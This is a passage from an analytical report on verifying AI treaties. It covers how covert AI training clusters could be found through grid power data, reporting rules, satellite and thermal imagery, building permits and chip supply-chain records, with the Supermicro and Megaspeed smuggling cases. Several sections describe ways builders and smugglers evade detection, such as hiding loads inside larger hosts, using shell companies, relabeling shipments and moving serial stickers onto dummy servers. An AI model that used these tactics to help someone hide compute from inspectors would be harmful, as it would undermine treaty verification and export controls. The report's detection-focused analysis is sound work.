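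*How to Catch a GPU* is more pessimistic about smaller sites. It finds that their power use doesn't distinguish them from outside, since hospitals, hotels, supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges also draw power continuously. It cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 MW. Much of the disagreement arises because Parshall relies on readings from inside the grid, which a utility can take at the start of a feeder line or at the transformers that serve its customers, but an outsider can't. In theory the data could also come straight from customers' meters, and about 85% of American commercial meters already record use at 15-minute or hourly intervals. Businesses have weaker legal protection against searches than households do, although Parshall mostly leaves legal questions aside.

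The method is weaker if the cluster shares a meter with a larger customer. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, since a smaller host would notice the difference. A cluster able to perform 10²⁷ FLOP in two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW, so its host would have to use more than 150 MW. Only around 50 industrial sites in the United States use that much, mostly refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills and semiconductor factories, so inspectors could visit them all. A 16-chip site needs a host that uses only 128 kW, and there are far more hosts of that size. Parshall calculates that finding at least one site of a scattered network would, in many scenarios, take about as many inspections as the US workplace safety agency now does, around 30,000 a year.

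This analysis leaves out data centers and cryptocurrency mines as hosts because it assumes that a treaty already requires their owners to declare them. Without such a treaty, they would be the obvious hosts. At Colossus 2, for example, a hidden 40 MW cluster would add about 4% to the power used by the computing equipment. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips rather than search for secret data centers, partly because distributed training could let many sites work as one.

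### Illegal mining as a test of detection

Utilities have spent years looking for hidden cryptocurrency mines, which are rooms or warehouses of computers that run calculations day and night to earn digital coins. Like an AI cluster, a mine draws electricity steadily and gives off heat. Miners often steal their electricity or operate without a license.

Parshall describes several cases of utilities finding loads smaller than that of a 16-chip AI site. Sacramento's utility flagged customers averaging more than 3.8 kW, about a seventh of what such a site would use, and gave lists of them to the police. The utility in Chelan County, Washington, found cryptocurrency mines in people's homes in 2018 by watching for sustained jumps in consumption. In Russia, an apartment that uses more than 30–40% of its building's electricity is likely to be inspected.

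Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, detected 5,133 electricity thefts through smart meters between 2021 and 2025, according to Parshall. The country's energy ministry put the utility's losses to illegal miners at about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) from 2020 to August 2025, and counted nearly 14,000 premises where they had operated. Many miners had bypassed their meters, so the utility installed meters at local substations to find areas that received more power than customers were paying for. The utility found many mines, but mining remained worthwhile for more than five years, which suggests that a typical mine ran long enough to make money before it was found. A training run that needed only 90 days might have finished in that time.

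Iran is a less encouraging case, and perhaps a better model of a large country with weak enforcement. In 2025, one power official there said the country had about 427,000 cryptocurrency mining machines, over 95% of them unlicensed, while another said it had more than 900,000 illegal ones. At roughly 3 kW per machine, the difference between the two counts is more than 1 GW, far more than a 40 MW cluster needs. The officials could tell that mining was contributing to their grid's power shortage, but apparently not how many machines there were.

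The most complete example comes from cannabis growing in British Columbia, Canada. By the early 2010s, growers there were stealing about 850 GWh a year, mostly to power lamps, according to Parshall. That is an average load of 97 MW, which Parshall estimates was spread over about 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kW, about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The utility, BC Hydro, combined data from about 9,000 devices on feeders and at customers' premises, calculated energy balances for each area, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

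Utilities can find thousands of small hidden loads when they invest in looking for them. But before BC Hydro did so, thieves were taking more than twice the power of a 40 MW cluster. Even after an 80% reduction, up to 19 MW of theft could have remained, about as much as a Blackwell cluster needs to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A real training run would have trouble using power scattered over hundreds of houses, though.

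These cases probably make detection look easier than it would be for AI. The utilities were losing money, so they had a strong reason to search, while an AI developer that pays its bills is a valuable customer. The counts also cover only the sites that somebody found. But miners can easily move their machines and switch them off when an inspector is near, while an AI developer would lose time and progress by doing so.

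The utilities in these cases also weren't working for the hider, as a state's own utility might be. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a treaty partner could steal grid data or install its own measuring devices. The stolen data would have to be detailed enough to show individual substations, and installing the devices would require either the state's consent or a spy.

### What operators have to report in late 2026

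Most governments have only recently begun to ask how much electricity data centers use. Their aim is to prevent blackouts and divide the cost of new power lines, not to find covert AI projects, but the reporting rules determine which records an investigator could request.

| Rule | Who reports | Smallest site covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data center reporting | Operators | 500 kW of computing equipment | In force, with yearly reports since 2024 |
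| US federal data center survey | Operators | 1 MW of computing equipment | Proposed |
| PJM's register of large loads | Utilities | 50 MW | Approved by FERC |
| Texas law on large loads | Developers requesting a connection | 75 MW | In force since June 2025 |

The European rule covers the smallest sites. Operators report their energy use, water use and other figures to a European database, which publishes totals rather than figures for individual sites. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt, so a government could use one to keep a military project out of the database.

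In the United States, no regular federal survey yet covers data centers specifically. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) runs ten regular electricity surveys, but they cover companies that produce, deliver or sell power, not those that use it, according to EIA (2025). In March 2026, the agency launched voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington State and the area around Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies with data centers in those areas and asked each to report on at least one data center, according to EIA (2026).

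The EIA proposed a national survey on November 27, 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover about 1,400 respondents once a year, and that the public can comment until January 26, 2027. The proposal does not specify whether answering would be compulsory. Senator Warren's office argues in a letter that a 1974 law already lets the EIA demand data from major energy users. But the agency has reason to be careful, because when it ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use in early 2024, an industry group sued, and the agency dropped the survey within weeks and agreed to destroy the answers.

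Congress may have provided a better check. On December 1, 2026, it passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which directs the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, an existing survey of utilities, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Utilities have no particular reason to hide a customer's cluster, so a site that an operator leaves out of its own survey response could still appear in the utility's figures, if the utility knows the site is used for computing.

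Rules for the largest loads are changing quickly. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large customers (Foley, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). The orders cover customers above 50 MW that connect at more than 69 kilovolts (Willkie, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*), but did not themselves change any rules. In July, PJM proposed its register, along with a plan to cut power to large users during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's wider plan for large loads, partly because its power cuts intruded on state authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC has since approved the requirement that utilities report customers of 50 MW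 or more (商傳媒).

Other bodies have proposed or adopted similar thresholds. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, has proposed to define a "computational load" as a customer above 50 MW with at least 25 MW of computing equipment, according to *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026). NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, sent FERC its own proposal in November, which would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). The Texas law starts at 75 MW, but it directly addresses duplicate requests by requiring developers to disclose whether they have filed a similar request elsewhere in the state.

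A 50 MW threshold makes sense for preventing blackouts but is too high for finding covert training. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days needs a building of 53 to 62 MW with H100s, but only about 19 MW with Blackwell chips. Even with H100s, the developer could stay below 50 MW by extending the run to four months. The European rule and the proposed federal survey would cover all of these sites, as well as the 4 MW site needed for 10²⁵ FLOP.

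Those two rules rely on operators to report themselves, and a covert developer would either report nothing or describe the site as something else. An investigator could catch this by comparing the operators' reports with the utilities' customer lists and visiting every site with a large, steady load that no operator had declared. In the United States, the law that would govern the EIA's survey would prevent this use of it, because the agency could publish only totals and use individual answers only for statistics.

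## What do satellite images, building permits and water permits show?

An investigator who can't get a utility's records can still buy a satellite image of a site and, in many places, read the permits its builder had to file. Epoch AI has taken this approach furthest in public, with a database that estimates the power and computing capacity of individual AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to find a site, date its construction, count its cooling equipment, estimate its power from that count, and then infer its compute. Each estimate relies on the one before it, so errors carry through to the compute figure.

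### Finding a site and dating its construction

Epoch AI usually starts its search for data centers with company announcements, news stories, social media and other databases. After the New York Times mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, its researchers looked through images of Madison County for freshly cleared land. They found likely buildings and confirmed them by comparing them with a known Amazon site in Indiana. They also find sites by luck. While looking for Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site in the same business park.

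Large AI data centers look like warehouses from above, except that they have rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation nearby. No single feature is enough to identify a data center, since factories have substations too. In China, the substation is often inside its own building, with only the cables visible.

Epoch AI uses free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites to work out when construction took place. Their pixels are ten meters across, which is enough to see when a builder clears the land and puts on a roof. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.

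A finished building changes very little on the outside, so it is harder to tell when the chips start running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses small clues to estimate this at a Chinese site. Satellite cameras record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored smears in the image. Epoch AI judged from these smears that the first building was operating by June 2025. In March 2026, it saw water vapor above that building's cooling towers but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

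What satellite images reveal depends on when they are taken. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map based on Epoch AI's data, draws a straight line between one satellite pass and the next, which may be five months later. A 90-day training run could start and finish between two passes, although the building would still be there afterward.

### From fans to chips

Cooling equipment has to carry away nearly all the power that the computers use, so its capacity is a guide to theirs. Epoch AI calculates:

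IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The researchers estimate the capacity of each unit with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. The model uses the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space. One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what the water flow in the site's permit implies.

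Based on the specifications of the cooling units, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice Epoch AI's estimate, because the same unit can run at different settings. Epoch AI found its estimates nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true capacity, and between 77% and 118% of a reference value in others. But it had tuned its model on the reference data after larger errors at first, so these figures probably overstate the model's accuracy. A separate analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a 40 MW cluster, that would mean an estimate between about 29 and 56 MW.

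Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Buildings that follow Amazon's standard design have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

The last step, converting power to compute, requires knowing the type of chip. Epoch AI sometimes learns the type from the company, but more often infers it from what the owner was buying at the time, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. The type of chip makes a large difference to the result, as a comparison of four sites shows. The power and compute figures are Epoch AI's, and the last column is calculated from them.

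| Site | Main chips | IT power | Compute | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha | Google TPUs of several generations | 237 MW | 199,000 H100e | 840 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100 and H200 | 340 MW | 276,000 H100e | 810 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 480 |

An analyst could therefore measure a secret site's power perfectly and still be wrong about its compute by a factor of 2.5 if they didn't know whether it held Huawei's chips or Nvidia's latest.

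Other evidence can narrow the estimate. Epoch AI had six figures for the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Colossus 2 provides a better test, because two groups counted its chillers separately and the company later published its own power figure. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reported 119 chillers in August 2025, enough for roughly 200 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reported 121 chillers and the same capacity two weeks later. In its stock market filing, the company gave a figure of about 210 MW for the site's first 110,000 processors.

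A site's power and compute don't show who is using its chips. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use the site's entire capacity, while SpaceXAI remained the owner. This required no change to the roof that satellite images could show. Even for Google's own Omaha site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, only as a "speculative" user.

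### How much of the world's compute is on the map?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's total. A version from late November lists 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads, but coverage had risen only to 46% by December 3. The newer sites are probably smaller, and the world's total is also growing.

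Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, so the other 54% should not be read as hidden. The estimate is also very uncertain, and the share of the world's AI compute outside the database could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. A secret cluster of 32,000 H100s would be far too small to show up as a gap in these totals.

*How to Catch a GPU* puts the smallest data center that satellites can find at about 10 MW, while Epoch AI puts it at 100 MW. The lower figure comes from a test by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 MW).

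Larger clusters are easier to spot because of their cooling equipment. A 10 MW cluster needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor, but typically has an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array of them beside a small building looks odd. A 1 MW cluster can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW cluster fits in a shipping container.

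The two limits are compatible because they apply to different tasks. Clymer's classifier had to recognize a data center in a picture, whereas Epoch AI first has to work out where to look. In a hypothetical country with 500,000 industrial buildings, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of them would give analysts 5,000 false alarms to sort through, even if it never missed a real data center. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that the 10 MW limit rests on one small test.

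### Checking announcements and permits from above

Satellite images are more reliable for checking a claim about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that has long used such images to study nuclear facilities, tried this at two data centers. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so its methods overlap with Epoch's.

The first case in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is a 100 MW data center that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Images from May 2024 show fenced construction yards on the site five months before Khazna announced the project, but nobody could have told from them that a data center was coming. Khazna announced on October 15 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this.

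Khazna's next claim, made on April 21, 2025, was that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 shows parts of the foundations still missing, and the frame was only nearing completion in late August. The author acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by the phrase. The company had also promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

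The second case is xAI's Colossus, now called Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee. The author identified the main hall, two kinds of cooling equipment and three substations. The local utility had published capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW for two of the substations. The third was about the same size as the 150 MW one, so the author inferred that it also had a capacity of 150 MW. This agrees with the utility's plans, but it was an easy test because those plans were already public.

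The gas turbines were a more important finding. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, gives the same three counts. At about 16.5 MW each, the 12 remaining turbines could supply about 198 MW. Finding the extra turbines took a chartered plane, and people already knew where to send it, which limits the discovery's usefulness as an example of what satellites can do.

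A similar check later showed that xAI had overstated the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis. Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that the site had reached 1 GW, but an Epoch AI image indicated only 350 MW of cooling, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI estimates that the site did not come close to 1 GW until mid-June. The companies in both Ajman and Memphis overstated their progress, whereas a covert project would understate its capacity. Images should help in that case too, provided the cooling equipment is visible.

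### What thermal images add

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so it may show whether a cooling unit is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a narrow temperature range across day and night may also be a sign of a data center, because its chips run constantly.

Little independent evidence exists on how well this works. The Federation of American Scientists leaves the question to future research, and Friedland (2025) only ran an exploratory test on free images of an Atlanta data center from the American satellite Landsat 8. Each Landsat thermal pixel is 100 meters across and covers 10,000 square meters. That is about three times the floor space that the racks for 32,000 H100s would need, so a pixel blends the coolers with the roof and the parking lot. The midday sun can deliver 10 MW to the same area, which makes a small cluster hard to pick out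 in daytime.

The London company SatVu offers much finer images. Its HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 meters, or about 800 pixels for each one of Landsat's. But according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), HotSat-2 can't correct for water vapor in the air as satellites that measure sea temperature accurately do. Those satellites compare two infrared wavelengths, which are longer than the ones HotSat-2 uses, and their images are far coarser. The missing correction should matter less for buildings, where an analyst mainly wants to know whether one cooler is warmer than the next.

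Most published examples come from companies that sell the images. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a picture of a 700 MW cryptocurrency mine in Texas that SatVu used to promote its service. The mine uses about 18 times as much power as a 39 MW cluster, and its heat looks much like an AI data center's. The picture was also old, since Payload reports that SatVu's previous satellite took it before the satellite's camera failed.

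*From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a report by the data company SynMax, describes thermal drone images of a 50 MW unit at Vineland Data Center 1. The unit had a reported start date of October 2025, but the images showed that all its rooftop coolers were cold. However, a drone has to fly close to the site, and a government can forbid that.

Thick cloud hides the ground from thermal imaging, so the satellite measures the temperature of the cloud top instead (*Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature*, 2026). Thin cloud is more misleading because it lowers the reading while leaving the ground visible. A passing shadow can also cool a surface temporarily.

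Two roofs at the same temperature can look different in thermal images because the radiation a surface gives off also depends on its emissivity, a measure of how efficiently it radiates (USGS, *Thermal Infrared Remote Sensing at Yellowstone 201*). If both roofs are at 27°C but one has an emissivity of 0.95 and the other 0.90, the second will look about 4°C cooler to an analyst who assumes their emissivities are equal. Insulation also hides some of the heat inside, and most of the heat leaves through the coolers rather than the roof. It therefore makes sense to compare a building with earlier images of itself under the same roof. *Detection of changes in the heat emissions signature of buildings* (Suaza-Medina, Lacasta and colleagues, 2025) looks for such changes in free satellite data as a sign of activity indoors.

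An operator could also pipe waste heat to nearby homes or greenhouses, which would spread it over a wider area. But homes need little heating in summer, so the site would still need coolers large enough for its full load, and ordinary images could show the coolers all year.

### What builders have to file

Permits can reveal a project before construction is visible in satellite images. The table shows the main types of US permits, though details vary by state and county.

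| Permit | What it discloses | When the builder files | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and land use | Address, floor area, number of buildings, applicant | Before construction | A holding company as applicant, or an existing building |
| Air pollution | Number and size of generators and gas turbines | Usually before installing them | Less backup power, or turbines in another jurisdiction |
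| Construction runoff | Location, area of earthworks, dates | Before earthworks of an acre or more | An existing building |
| Water withdrawal | Source and daily volume | Before pumping | Municipal supply or dry cooling |
| Wastewater discharge | Flow, temperature, chemicals, outlet | Normally at least 180 days before discharge | A municipal sewer or dry cooling |

Air permits are probably the most useful, because nearly every data center has diesel generators and the permit application lists their capacity. A 60 MW building with full backup would need about 24 generators of 2.5 MW each. Applications often include blueprints and the owner's name. *Business Insider* mapped American data centers by requesting these documents from state and local authorities, according to Site Selection's *Investor Watch* (2025). But Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is sometimes far below a site's peak power,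 increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Counting generators can therefore underestimate a site's size.

Builders can also choose which authority issues their permits. For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes. An investigator reading only Tennessee's air permits would have missed them. A more basic weakness is that a permit lists what a company asked for, which may not match what it installed, as the extra turbines at Colossus 1 show.

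Water permits are most useful for detecting sites with evaporative cooling. The 39 MW run described earlier would evaporate about 1.4 million liters (370,000 gallons) a day. Georgia, for example, requires a permit to withdraw more than 100,000 gallons a day from a well or river, so a site there with its own supply would need one. If the site buys water from the city instead, its use is included in the city's total, and the only separate record may be a bill. The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use confidential before releasing the figures in 2022. Similarly, a site that drains into a sewer needs the sewer operator's approval rather than a federal discharge permit.

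A closed-loop site with dry cooling may need neither kind of water permit. Epoch AI lists only air-cooled equipment at Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, so it may leave a smaller water record than a much smaller site with cooling towers. But its huge arrays of fans are among the easiest things to see in satellite images, so an investigator who finds no water permit should look for fans.

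Shell companies and confidentiality agreements mostly hide names. Meta, for example, has used a holding company called Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. Local officials who have signed a confidentiality agreement may be unable to name the tenant, but the application still needs an address, and a large building is hard to deny once construction starts. This secrecy hinders investigators more if they search by company name or want to know what the building is for.

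Converting an existing building requires less permitting paperwork than constructing a new one. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory, and Colossus 2 began in a warehouse. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Meta's Prometheus site started as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to AI in early 2025. The original permits for these sites describe their old use, although new generators and coolers may require new permits.

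The United States also has no national register of these documents, so an investigator has to search county by county, and some counties put nothing online. In *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, Yglesias (2026) describes giving up on an article because he could not find out how many data centers were built in 2025.

### If the builder is a determined state

Nearly all of this evidence comes from builders who were not hiding their projects. Musk posted chip counts online, and Huawei's Horinger project began with an official ceremony. The error figures for Epoch AI's method come from sites like these, so we can't infer much from them about its accuracy at a site designed to mislead.

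The evidence is also mostly American. Only three of the 86 sites in September's database were Chinese, which Globaia attributes to the limits of open sources, not to where the compute is. Leaks can still reveal sites in other countries. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans a data center of about 1 GW at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays that it could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. The sources disclosed the location more than a year before that, so satellites can now monitor the site.

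If a state prevents such leaks and publishes no permits, investigators have only satellite images to search. The Federation of American Scientists says commercial images cost $15 or more per square kilometer. At $15, photographing China's 9.6 million square kilometers once would cost about $144 million. A rival government with its own satellites could afford the coverage, and could narrow the search to industrial areas and new construction. It would still have to recognize the right building, and a cluster in an old factory might involve no new construction.

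The state has to get rid of the heat, but instead of disguising the coolers or building underground, it could build in the open and call the site an ordinary cloud data center. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images would show the difference. Baker and colleagues expect images to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites, which a treaty would have to provide for.

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if its builder is actively hiding it, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 16,000 to 32,000 H100s, which is well within that range. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would need at least 160,000, which is above the range, unless the state spread the work over several sites or took longer.

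## Can AI chips be followed from the factory to the data center?

A cluster that satellites miss still needs AI chips, and most of the world's supply comes from a few factories. A monitor could follow each chip from the factory to the data center where it is installed, and look for any that dropped out of the records along the way. The records are very good when a chip leaves the factory, but they get worse with each resale.

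### From silicon wafer to server rack

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but pay others to make them. Nvidia's main manufacturer is TSMC, which prints the design onto silicon wafers 30 cm across. Each wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. If 70% of them worked, the 32,000 H100s needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 760 wafers. Mistakes are expensive, so TSMC tracks every wafer through its factory, and its count should be close to exact.

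TSMC or a packaging company then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of this memory. An H100 uses five stacks, so 32,000 H100s need 160,000 stacks. The memory makers' sales can therefore be used to check how many processors were made, and a chip designer that underreported its output would have to explain where the extra memory went.

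Server makers then install the chips and record their serial numbers. After that, the supply chain spreads out, because cloud companies and distributors may resell the servers several times and move them across several borders.

| Stage | Main firms | Useful records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Huawei | Factory orders, sales by customer | Little information after the first sale |
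| Fabrication | TSMC, or SMIC in China | Wafers, working chips per wafer | A front company can place the order |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks sold to each customer | Customers can stockpile |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Finished chips and their identities | Rejected chips may still work |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro | Chips in each server, buyer, delivery address | Buyers can lie about the end user |
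| Distribution | Many resellers and cloud companies | Invoices, end-user statements | Each resale adds another set of books |
| Customs | National authorities | Type of goods, value, weight, destination | False labels, usually no serial numbers |
| Installation | Data center owner | Inventory, repair records | The owner may be the one hiding the chips |

Customs records are an unreliable way to trace AI chips, although the weight of a large cluster could help it stand out. The 4,000 servers that hold 32,000 H100s weigh about 130 kg each, or 520 tons in total, enough to fill about four cargo jumbo jets. But the customs categories for AI servers also cover ordinary computers, and smugglers can lie about what they are shipping. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes smugglers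 relabeling shipments as tea or toys.

A count of the world's AI chips would have to be nearly complete to rule out a secret cluster. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a world stock of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. A cluster of 32,000 H100s would be 0.15% of that, so monitors could account for 99.8% of the stock and still miss it. Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has blamed smuggling on leakage from his "customer's customer's customer". Nvidia has an interest in blaming such distant buyers, but its sales records do become less informative each time the chips change hands.

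### The Supermicro case

Chip smuggling into China is the best available test of these records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smugglers have to hide the chips from the US government and often from the seller. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang told senators in December 2026 that he believed computers with Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China.

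The largest scheme that US prosecutors had alleged by April 2026 involved servers made by the American company Supermicro. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a cofounder of the manufacturer and a manager in its Taiwan office had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. False documents allegedly named that company as the end user. After the manufacturer delivered the servers, a logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent many of them on to China.

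Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of the $2.5 billion in hardware reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. If the spring shipments had the same mix of chips, the smugglers moved the equivalent of about 29,000 H100s in about three weeks, far more than the 16,000 needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit format.

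As orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance team became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, but insiders allegedly got the holds lifted, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers. Before the US Commerce Department inspected in December, the warehouse's surveillance cameras filmed one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial number stickers and moving them onto the dummies.

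An inspector who only read the stickers would have counted every dummy as a real server. Switching on a few of them would probably have exposed the trick. The inspections were also late. The August audit came about three months after the spring shipments, the Commerce inspection seven months after, and the criminal charges ten months after. A 90-day training run that started in June could have ended before the government inspectors arrived.

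### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is a clearer example of how comparing two sets of records can reveal missing chips. Bloomberg reporters found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia had cataloged servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI calculates that the missing 50,000, apparently mostly from the Blackwell generation, would amount to about 111,000 H100 equivalents. That is enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly two weeks.

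Some of the missing processors may have been in transit, in storage, or at a site that Nvidia hadn't cataloged, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone smuggled 50,000 of them. But an inspector could have detected a gap this large by checking a small sample. If 37% of the processors were missing and the inspector picked ten serial numbers at random from the import records and asked to see those processors, the chance that all ten would be there is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%. The inspector would need a full list of serial numbers and a way to tell real processors from dummies.

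Investigators moved more slowly than that. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity, but it did not request Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed until May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. Oreskovic links to testimony in which Huang said that Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because Megaspeed wouldn't open some boxes. That refusal may have been more useful evidence than the count.

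Singapore's police have found no offense in the Megaspeed case but are still investigating, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). 黃's *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (2026) reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to review its conduct. The company has also announced an audit to account for all its restricted processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

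On December 8, 2026, US prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, of using his companies as a front to order servers for Megaspeed and customers in China. Shao and the Taiwan manager are fugitives, and the Supermicro cofounder is awaiting trial. The new indictment charges individuals, not Megaspeed. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Nvidia's chief executive broke the law.

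This connection makes the chips harder to count. In April, Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate because reporting suggested that Megaspeed bought from Nvidia and a different server maker. If some of the same servers appear in both cases, adding the cases counts them twice. But if Shao's orders were in addition to the 136,000 processors that Megaspeed is known to have imported, the company may have handled more chips than anyone had counted.

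### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's total compute. The estimate excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. Epoch AI used two methods, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips for sale inside China.

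The diversion method starts with a list of alleged cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of this, so the list depends heavily on two cases that no court has decided. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increases it to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed:

smuggled compute = credible allegations ÷ share of diversion detected

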